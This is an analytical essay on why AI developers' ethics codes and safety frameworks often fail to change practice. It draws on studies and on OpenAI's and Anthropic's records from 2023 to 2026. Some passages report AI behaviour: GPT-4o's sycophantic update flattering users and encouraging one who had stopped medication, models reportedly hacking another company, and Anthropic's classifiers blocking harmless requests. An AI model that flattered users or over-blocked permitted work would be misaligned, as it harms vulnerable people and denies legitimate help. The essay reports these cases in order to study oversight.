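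The participants were 63 students on a software engineering course and 105 American software developers with at least five years' experience. Each imagined they had just joined a fictional company as a lead developer. The researchers told 29 students and 49 professionals, chosen at random, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The control group of 34 students and 56 professionals read only that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards.

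Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, many adapted from dilemmas that programmers had posted online. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any scenario, among either students or professionals.

In one scenario, developers could either download company data to a personal hard drive to work at home or stay late at the office. About 84% of professionals chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code of ethics. Another scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker's software detected emissions inspections and reduced pollution only during them. Among professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 of 49 (43%) said they would write the cheating software, compared with 21 of 56 (38%) in the control group. The difference could easily be due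 to chance, but a code that a company calls the backbone of its culture should have discouraged more people.

The experiment cannot show that codes are useless, because its groups were small. If professionals split about evenly on a scenario, the code would have had to change the answers of roughly 27 in every 100 for the researchers to have a four in five chance of detecting the effect. Correcting for the 11 tests they ran would have required an even larger effect. The experiment would probably have missed the effect of a code that swayed one developer in ten, even though such a code would be well worth having.

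The control group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards. The comparison therefore shows what a detailed code adds to a general assurance, but gives little evidence of how either compares with not mentioning ethics at all. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier experiments in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when participants had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

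The setting was also far from a real job. Participants glanced at a document, said what they would do, and faced no consequences. They had no employer that had adopted the code, no manager to enforce it, and no colleagues who took it seriously. An employee who works under a policy for years might absorb it in a way that a volunteer with a questionnaire does not. On the other hand, the volunteers had no launch or bonus at risk, so they gave up nothing by doing the right thing. If a code doesn't change people's decisions under those conditions, it may have little effect on a team that is already behind schedule.

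Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when the researchers asked afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories. None of the 19 had chosen to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers suggest that examples of what went wrong elsewhere may influence developers more than principles do. However, knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Vivid examples also have limits, particularly when the next danger looks different from the last, as NASA found when it lost the space shuttle Columbia years after the Challenger disaster.

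### What product managers do, and what goes with it

Ethics staff often described product managers as the people who decide. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers about generative AI. They interviewed 25 in the United States, mostly in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people in product management roles. About half of those surveyed were product managers, and the rest did related work such as product marketing and design. Everyone in the study used generative AI at work or was building it into products.

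About 80% of those surveyed had taken at least one of eight actions that the researchers counted as responsible practice.

| Action | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taking training in ethical or responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asking about the data or model to learn its limitations | 38.3% |
| Building in transparency, for example by documenting data | 30.7% |
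| Using methods that help explain a model's output | 30.4% |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the system misbehave) | 14.2% |
| None of these | 19.8% |

The 80% figure is generous because it includes respondents who reported only one action, and some of the actions are minor. A training course, for example, does not by itself change a product. Each action was reported by fewer than half of respondents. The least common was adversarial testing, which is also the closest to what a safety framework calls for.

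Smith and colleagues then compared people who had taken each action with people who had not. All eight actions were more common where respondents reported committed leaders, ethical principles or a policy on generative AI. The researchers treat principles as general values and policies as rules that require concrete actions. Clear incentives were also associated with most of the actions, but the association was not statistically significant for privacy or transparency. Smith and colleagues infer that one person can take easy steps unprompted, such as reading a supplier's terms of service, while audits and adversarial tests need money, specialists and a manager who wants them done.

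The largest association was between having a policy and doing adversarial testing, with an odds ratio of 14.44. Smith and colleagues describe this as making the practice up to fourteen times more likely, but the ratio compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of managers without a policy did adversarial testing, this ratio would imply that about 43% of otherwise similar managers with a policy did, between eight and nine times the rate. Most associations were much weaker. Principles had an odds ratio of 1.83 for protecting privacy, which would raise a rate of 40% to about 55%.

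These differences are large, and the document probably didn't cause all of them. The same people reported both their company's policies and their own actions, so someone interested in ethics might notice more of the policies and remember more of the actions. Smith and colleagues also suggest that a company may introduce training at the same time as it publishes principles, which could explain why the two were so strongly associated. Google paid for the study, and a large technology company helped recruit the interviewees, though the researchers assured them that the company would not see their answers.

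McNamara and colleagues' experiment found no effect of a code, while Smith and colleagues' survey found strong associations with policies. Both results could be right. The experiment tested a text alone, whereas a policy in a real company may come with a budget, a form to complete and a boss who asks about it. If so, most of a policy's effect comes from these arrangements, and the text has little effect by itself. The survey cannot confirm this, because careful companies may be more likely both to write policies and to test their products.

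### Decoupling from below

In Meyer and Rowan's account, managers help to keep policy and practice apart by inspecting little and leaving goals vague. But even when managers sincerely want staff to follow a policy, staff may not do so if nobody knows whose job it is, or if the people who could act on it have stronger reasons to do something else.

One reason AI ethics principles aren't followed is that even willing engineers can't always tell what a principle requires. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge for them or their team. Ali and colleagues heard that when an ethics worker recommended a tool for measuring fairness, engineers would ask what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer.

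Unclear roles are another problem. Ethics staff and engineers tended to think that product managers decided ethical questions. The product managers saw themselves as maintaining standards set by more senior managers, and some assumed that a specialist team had already checked. One told Smith and colleagues about trusting coworkers to have approved the AI tool as responsible, because so many teams dealt with a product before its release. That belief is reasonable in a large company, but if everyone holds it, nobody checks the tool.

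Extra reviewers can therefore make things worse. Suppose that one reviewer, working alone, would catch 90% of problems. The company adds two more, and all three relax because they trust one another, so that each now catches only half. If their misses are independent, the share of problems that gets past all of them is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%,

compared with 10% for the single careful reviewer. On paper the company has tripled its oversight.

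Incentives can create the same gap even when everyone understands the rule and knows who is responsible. Alessia Vlasceanu, a researcher at the University of Manchester, interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations, in work supervised by the computer scientist Caroline Jay. The university's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that the engineers could readily identify problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many could also describe safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to. Their organisations rewarded speed, and raising a concern could damage a career. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". If they are right, more ethics training would achieve little, because the engineers already know what they would be taught.

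Senior managers may not be able to see the gap. The Institute of Business Ethics, a British organisation, and its partner Acteon interviewed senior leaders in ethics, AI and technology about how employees used generative AI. CheckPoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don’t Always Change Behaviour* (2026) reports that the leaders found it hard to know what people were doing, and some recognised that their organisations had no clear way to check. Many also worried that principles alone took too little account of human behaviour. The leaders were talking about staff who use AI at work, few of whom build it. But like NASA's senior reviewers, they depended on other people for information about the risk.

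*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, concludes that ethics lost out mainly because of how organisations were structured, and seldom because anyone explicitly suppressed it. Ethics was visible in all the cases but had much less influence on decisions, whatever the organisation's design.

It is harder to show that a gap is unintended. An executive who leaves an ethics team without authority may have overlooked the problem or may find the arrangement convenient. Ali and colleagues suggest that leaders perhaps gave little support because the role was meant to be symbolic, and one former ethics worker told them that sometimes no vice-president was willing to defend the team when it got in the way of a launch. Interviews with junior staff cannot settle what executives intended. The executives' response once they learn of the gap is better evidence. If they assign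 the responsibility, pay for the work and accept some delays, the gap was probably unintended. If they hear about it every year and only commission more training, it is fair to conclude that they accept it.

### How far this applies to catastrophic risk

Probably few of the people in these studies worked under a safety framework. Ali and colleagues' paper appeared in June 2023, before Anthropic published the first one. Most of Smith and colleagues' survey respondents worked outside the technology industry, in fields such as manufacturing, retail and finance, and some of the product managers they interviewed complained that they could not see inside the models they relied on. The ethics-focused jobs that Ali and colleagues' interviewees describe also make up far less of the field than they did. Donig reports in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that such positions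 fell from 58% of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical roles concerned with compliance and regulation grew to dominate the field.

Frameworks also fix some of the problems the ethics staff complained about. An engineer who asks what score matters can look up a threshold, even if it is imprecise. The intern had to prove that a product was causing harm, which was nearly impossible. Under a framework, evaluators can instead test what a model is able to do before anyone is hurt. The framework also specifies who makes the decision.

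In these respects, a framework is more like the formal reviews that a few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described than like a list of principles. At their companies, every product had to have an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. These interviewees mostly liked the system, and others pointed to existing privacy and security checks as a model. Interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists, but thought a checklist could at least bring a problem to an expert's attention. So the poor record of principles without authority is only weak evidence against frameworks, which give someone the authority to stop a launch.

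Whether that person uses it depends on pressures that have little to do with the kind of harm involved. Safety evaluators can also receive a model late, lose their contacts in a reorganisation or work for a manager whose promotion depends on shipping. Some of these pressures are probably stronger at a leading AI developer. An ethics worker could often propose a fairly cheap remedy, such as relabelling a dataset, but a company that halted development of a flagship model could lose its lead. A catastrophe would harm the company far more and would also endanger its staff, which gives everyone there a personal reason to care that they may lack when an algorithm is biased. But staff have a set launch date to meet, and the catastrophe may never happen.

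Diffused responsibility may carry over most easily. The product manager who trusted that colleagues had checked had only a vague idea who those colleagues were. Someone at a company with a large safety team and a published framework has much better reason for the same trust, so may feel even less need to ask questions. But evaluators still depend on other staff to tell them about late changes to a model or odd results in training. An engineer who sees one may say nothing, assuming that the people responsible for noticing it already have.

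## OpenAI from 2023 to 2025: a computing pledge and two launches

OpenAI wrote far more about safety in 2023 and 2024 than it had before. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted 64 uses of "safe" and related words in the company's web articles from 2022, 384 in those from 2023 and 687 in those from 2024. Part of the rise may be because the company published more. During this period, some of its safety staff were running short of computing power and time.

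### A fifth of the company's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend). Such research needs many specialised chips, so a promise of computing power, or compute, mattered a lot to the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to this work over the next four years.

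The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of what it would acquire later. If the company had secured 100 units by then and went on to use 1,000 over the four years, the pledge would come to 20 units, or 2% of the total. The announcement gave no figure for the computing power already secured, so outsiders didn't know how much OpenAI was promising.

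OpenAI also left the timing open. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the pledged computing power in the fourth. The announcement was unclear about who would get the chips. It introduced the pledge as support for the new team but described the goal as solving superintelligence alignment, a problem to which OpenAI expected many teams to contribute.

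In practice, the Superalignment team drew on the company's regular computing budget, which managers reset every quarter. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its share never came close to 20%. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

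Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work. He had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over the computing power OpenAI had publicly pledged. Another source said the shortage went back to the team's beginning.

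None of this proves that OpenAI broke its promise as written. On an even schedule of 5% a year, it would have owed only about 4% by May 2024, and Kahn does not report what share the team actually received. If most of the computing power was to come in the fourth year, nobody could show a breach before 2027. The refused requests are stronger evidence against OpenAI. It may have refused other teams too, because everyone wanted chips, but the purpose of reserving a share is to guarantee a team computing power when chips are scarce.

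Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* reports. OpenAI then disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

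Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures among staff known for their concern about AI safety. The count alone is weak evidence of what they believed, because OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them for allegedly leaking information and only some of the others gave safety as their reason. One of those was Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, who wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their equity. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, former staff who criticised the company risked losing their equity.

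Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that they did not yet know when future models would meet the company's safety bar, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. They also wanted to emphasize testing models under development over theoretical work about later ones. This research strategy is defensible, but the computing pledge had been about those later models.

OpenAI gave a fuller answer that summer, when Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a group of US senators that it would keep its promise, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). He wrote that OpenAI had always meant the computing power for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman also referred to safety efforts "across the entire company" in a post that NDTV quotes.

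The 2023 announcement supports them only in part. OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute, but to the problem of superintelligence. It described Superalignment as an addition to its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If that work counts towards the 20% computing pledge, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge by relabelling what it was already doing.

### GPT-4o and a week of tests

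OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, shortly before Leike left. It was the first major model the company put through its new Preparedness Framework. In 2023, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously.

Three people told The Washington Post that some safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Testers completed the evaluations in a single week, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

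A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. He had foreseen the problem in April and had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

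OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn’t cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff. She said the company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. OpenAI reports in its system card for the model that more than 100 outside testers tried various versions between early March and late June, so the week in question was only part of the testing. Some of the outside work took place after the launch.

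OpenAI had already decided when the safety procedure must end, but it followed the procedure in the narrowest sense, since none of the people in the article said that staff had skipped a test. The fallback plan also gave the test results some influence over what OpenAI released. An executive who can ship an older model on the same day is more likely to accept a bad result than one who has to cancel the launch, because they have much less to lose.

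But the plan worked only if testers could recognise a bad result in time. If a model gave useful help with some steps of making a pathogen but failed at others, testers might need new questions and another round with biologists to judge how dangerous it was. With the launch a few days away, they would have to choose between raising a concern they could not fully support and treating the result as a pass. The Safety Advisory Group would face the same choice with even less time. OpenAI completed the tests but left little time for the follow-up that an unclear result would need.

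GPT-4o was also an easy first case, because staff expected it to pass. Normalisation of deviance could begin this way, since a week of testing will seem sufficient until a company has a model that needs three weeks. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, said he had already noticed a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates.

Staff seem to have doubted the timetable more than the tests. The preparedness representative defended the results and said top executives fully supported his team, but he also said, "Let's not do it again." Many other employees were dismayed that the company had treated its new procedure as an afterthought. The party invitation showed staff that management regarded the launch as settled, and staff judge how much safety counts partly from such signals. The invitation didn't make the tests any worse, though, and OpenAI had a fallback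 model ready, so it could have held the party whatever the test results were.

### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged flattery, but the Preparedness Framework did not include it among its severe risks.

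OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the update. OpenAI trains a model partly by rating its responses and adjusting the model to produce more responses like those that score well. For this update, it added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People often approve of answers that agree with them. Combined with other changes, the new rating probably weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

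Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It had no test for sycophancy at this stage, although researchers elsewhere in the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. It then ran an A/B test, which compares responses to two versions of a product, and the small number of users who received the update seemed to like it.

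OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, in what it called "vibe checks". These testers knew the Model Spec thoroughly, and some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update that had good metrics. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers had warned OpenAI. The company wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The newspaper's report in Khaleej Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, says that staff called the update HH and that the Model Behavior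 team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said it felt off. The Decoder's summary of the same reporting adds that the team found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

If The Decoder's version is right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning from the people whose job was to give it, whereas OpenAI's own version implies that it discounted a vague one. OpenAI wrote its account within days, when memories were fresh, but had an interest in playing down the warning. The employees spoke months later, when the problem was widely known and hindsight could easily have shaped their memories. In both versions, testers had doubts and favourable user data outweighed them.

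The user data was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and its A/B test measures included the same clicks. A model trained to please users would tend to score well on those measures. Testing the update on ten times as many users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. The testers' impressions were less precise, but they were the only check without this flaw.

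OpenAI also had a commercial incentive to favor HH. Employees told The New York Times that users of HH were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day, and The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of the product's success. Outsiders can't easily tell whether executives took the higher return rates as evidence that the model was good or simply wanted users to return more often.

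OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

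Probably few users were so vulnerable, but ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If such encouragement was dangerous for one in 100,000 of them, that would be 5,000 people.

Georgetown Law also points out that OpenAI had cut its safety workforce substantially over the previous year. The cuts may have made problems harder to find in general, but in this case the remaining staff noticed something and the company released the model anyway.

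OpenAI changed its launch rules within days. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

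### What outweighed the safety staff

OpenAI's leaders seem to have been better informed than NASA's senior reviewers were before the Challenger launch. Executives refused Superalignment's requests, and Murati knew in April that the schedule for testing GPT-4o would be tight. Whoever approved the 2025 update considered the testers' doubts before overriding them. Structural secrecy therefore explains little of what happened, because the concerns reached people with the power to act, and those people gave other things more weight.

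The two cases needed different remedies. The Superalignment team needed someone responsible for giving it a stated number of chips each quarter. Without that person, each refusal looked like an ordinary decision about resources, and no single refusal broke the pledge. The GPT-4o evaluators needed a timetable that started when they received the finished model, so that any delay in finishing the model would also delay the launch.

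The testers in 2025 had finished their check and reported what they found, so more chips or time would not have helped them. They needed OpenAI to have decided beforehand how much weight to give their impressions against favourable numbers. Its new rules do this, at least on paper, and are the kind of prior agreement that Kroll and colleagues call for.

### Whether the changes held

Of the three responses, the new launch rules look most like recoupling, because OpenAI admitted that it had made a bad decision and changed the procedure that had allowed it. The company also had unusually good reasons to act, since users could see the flattery for themselves and restoring the old model was easy. A shortage of chips or a hurried test for biological risks is much harder for outsiders to notice, so the company would be under less pressure to correct it.

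The best evidence that OpenAI kept to its rules would be an update that it withheld because testers disliked it, even though users loved it, but outsiders would seldom hear of one. Some evidence suggests that the old pressure remained. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, the blogger ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal article on how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' preferences between pairs of responses. The Journal article compares this with the user signals that Altman mentioned in a later memo to staff. A company can use such signals and still let testers block a launch, but it will keep producing models that users like and testers want to block.

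After the GPT-4o launch, Held said that OpenAI would allow more time for testing, but the Post's article mentions no minimum testing time. Murati, who had agreed to the fallback plan, announced in September 2024 that she was leaving, as did McGrew on the same day (Fortune, 2024). An informal understanding with an executive may end when the executive leaves.

In 2026 OpenAI gave up much more than a few days when it suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It said the suspension had hurt it competitively, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But InfoCom also cites reporting that linked the pause to a series of security incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought models that had hacked another company that July might already have crossed a line at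 which OpenAI's own policy required a pause. OpenAI wrote its framework so that it would stop before an incident, though stopping afterwards is still better than carrying on.

There is little sign that OpenAI brought its practice back into line with the computing pledge. It reaffirmed the pledge in broader terms, then at the end of 2024 dissolved AGI Readiness, another team that worked on long-term risks. Piedmont Exedra reports that Rosie Campbell, a former member of the team, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI, but the suit was about whether the company had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether she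 was right about the research.

Altman made another broad promise in September 2026, that independent evaluators would work inside OpenAI with the same access as employees. In November the company signed agreements with four outside organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. Superalignment also received less than the 2023 pledge promised, and the public learned of its missing chips mainly from people who were afraid to give their names. Outsiders will find the new gap easier to check. Apollo Research, one of the four, is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals limit its conclusions.

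## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the people who work under it

When OpenAI made its computing pledge in July 2023, it made nobody responsible for delivering the chips. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published two months later, put one executive in charge of compliance. It also committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

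### The commitment to pause

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help people with modest skills and resources make biological or chemical weapons. It was meant to prevent misuse of a model and theft of its weights. If a model's capabilities required safeguards that Anthropic did not yet have, the company had to pause. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it better understood what such models could do.

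Anthropic meant the pause to work mainly as an incentive. At the companies Ali and colleagues studied, a product manager who lent engineers to the ethics team risked missing a launch date and gained little. Under Anthropic's policy, a model could not launch until its safeguards worked, so lending engineers to the safety team became the quickest way to launch, even for a manager who did not care about biological weapons. METR and its collaborators had hoped to create this kind of forcing function.

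The incentive depends on staff believing that the company would stop. A manager who expects the rule to change within a couple of months has little reason to help. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies with METR and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on this one, points out that the company could always revise the text. In the policy, Anthropic also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

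Even so, many staff seem to have believed the commitment was firm. One critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees said that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to account. Karnofsky agrees that this impression was easy to get, and says Anthropic was responsible for it.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge, and staff can anonymously report possible breaches to the officer. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and the chief science officer, took over the role in October 2024. Someone that senior can get a reply from any department, which the ethics workers in earlier studies often could not. But a cofounder also has a large stake in each launch, and an employee who thinks the officer has misread the policy needs someone else to tell.

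In February 2026 Anthropic added more channels for reporting breaches and an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach. The informal route may be more useful, since an engineer who notices something odd will rarely be sure enough to make an accusation. Since April, Anthropic has also had to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly. The Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

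### Preparing for ASL-3

Preparation for ASL-3 is the clearest case of the policy changing people's work. In October 2024 Anthropic described a plan with four layers of protection against misuse. The company would control which customers could use a model with looser restrictions. Separate AI models called classifiers would screen requests and answers in real time. Anthropic would also use slower, more thorough monitoring to find anything the classifiers missed, and staff would quickly repair the system when someone found a jailbreak, a way to trick a model past its safeguards. Karnofsky says that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy.

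Building good classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that run Claude and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the partners who sell access to Claude to run the same checks. These people had different bosses, deadlines and opinions about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many of them. Karnofsky thinks that without a declared goal, some teams would have made the work a priority and others would not, and that the protection would have been weak because so many things had to go right at once.

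Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The burden of proof was on those who wanted to go ahead without stricter safeguards, unlike at NASA on the eve of the Challenger launch.

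The safeguards also block many legitimate requests, because the classifiers are meant to catch nearly every dangerous one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, described this drawback in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces. Amodei said that biologists joke about how restrictive Claude is and that competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. He was defending his company's record, so he had reason to emphasize its sacrifices, but customers and competitors could easily contradict him if he had made this one up.

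Some of the effects lasted. Anthropic wrote a report on the safeguards to explain to its board and the public why it believed it met the standard. Since then, when someone has proposed loosening a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This is a small case of recoupling, because staff now use a document written partly for outsiders when they make decisions.

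The security half of ASL-3 went less smoothly because staff disagreed about what it required. Some thought that even a skilled employee with authorised access to a model's weights should be unable to steal them, while others thought the standard did not cover such people. On 14 May 2025, the month it had to comply, Anthropic adopted the easier reading by amending a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky considers the harder goal unrealistic in the time available. He may well be right, but staff who had been working towards it learned that Anthropic could narrow a requirement as the deadline approached.

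Much of the security work went into limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's network. Model weights are very large files, so a limit like this can slow their theft. If a model took up 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 could leave each day without raising an alarm, stealing it would take 100 days. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the emphasis on weights drew effort away from duller improvements that would have protected the company against many kinds of attack. If it did, that would be a mild form of means-ends decoupling.

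### The lapses of the first year

Anthropic disclosed its early lapses on 15 October 2024, in a review of how well it had followed the policy since September 2023. The three-day delay was the smallest of the four lapses. The company had also changed its tests of how well models work autonomously without updating the policy to match, though an ambiguous passage might have required it to do so.

The missing test techniques could have mattered more than the delay. They were chain-of-thought prompting, in which testers ask the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, in which they let it try a task several times and keep the best answer. If a model succeeds at a difficult step in one attempt out of ten, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail. Someone who tries ten times, as a patient criminal would, has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). Anthropic judged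 it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and began tracking such gaps.

The last lapse concerned a safety margin. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model could still be scaled up about sixfold before becoming dangerous. In one area of risk, staff had not designed the tests to establish this margin, and Anthropic admitted that nobody could yet predict it with confidence. The company had therefore published a requirement that its own evaluators did not know how to meet. They relied on rough predictions instead, as Anthropic acknowledged in the next version of the policy.

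Outsiders know about these lapses only because Anthropic reported them, so the company also chose how to describe them. The disclosure is still a good sign, since a company that wanted its policy only for show would have had little reason to look for a three-day delay. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make its rules more flexible.

### Version 3

By the end of 2025 Anthropic was preparing for ASL-4. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky thought the only plausible ways to do so in time were to pause development, potentially for years, or to put so much into security that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which describes security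 against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

According to Karnofsky, this undermined the incentive that had worked for ASL-3. The earlier goal had been concrete and urgent, but preparing for ASL-4 seemed to mean choosing between long shots that would probably waste effort and small improvements made in the hope that the requirement would not apply soon. The people who assessed the models were in a worse position, because everyone knew that declaring a model over the threshold could halt the company with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be good enough, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

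He has a stake in the matter, since he led the rewriting and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. But his admission that the company's risk assessors were under pressure to find low risk reflects badly on Anthropic, which makes that part of his account more believable.

If his account is right, making launches depend on safety gives product teams a reason to help build safeguards, but it also gives evaluators a reason to find that the model does not need them. The second incentive grows stronger the more a bad result would burden the company. The requirements of ASL-3 were manageable, so Anthropic could activate it on ambiguous evidence. The evidence was ambiguous again in early February 2026, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that such judgements, which rested partly on staff surveys, were becoming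 more subjective than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write a detailed case about the risk of sabotage by the model, and it published a report on that risk anyway. A company can err on the side of caution much more easily when that means writing a report than when it could mean years of delay.

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026, after Amodei and the board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Anthropic no longer commits to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fall short. Kaplan told TIME that it did not make sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that test results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and that governments had moved slowly in any case. It could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 so that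 compliance was easy, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

In place of the pause, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it grades publicly but does not treat as binding. Karnofsky expects the goals to motivate staff because missing one would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews. Staff may find these consequences easier to believe in than a halt to training, though they are less severe.

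Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the change leaves the company with almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because it promises to make a good argument for each decision but judges the argument itself. Other critics objected that the pause had been the main point of the policy. They said that employees had defended the policy to outsiders on those grounds, that people had chosen careers because of it, and that Anthropic had given up the pause as soon as it seemed likely to become expensive.

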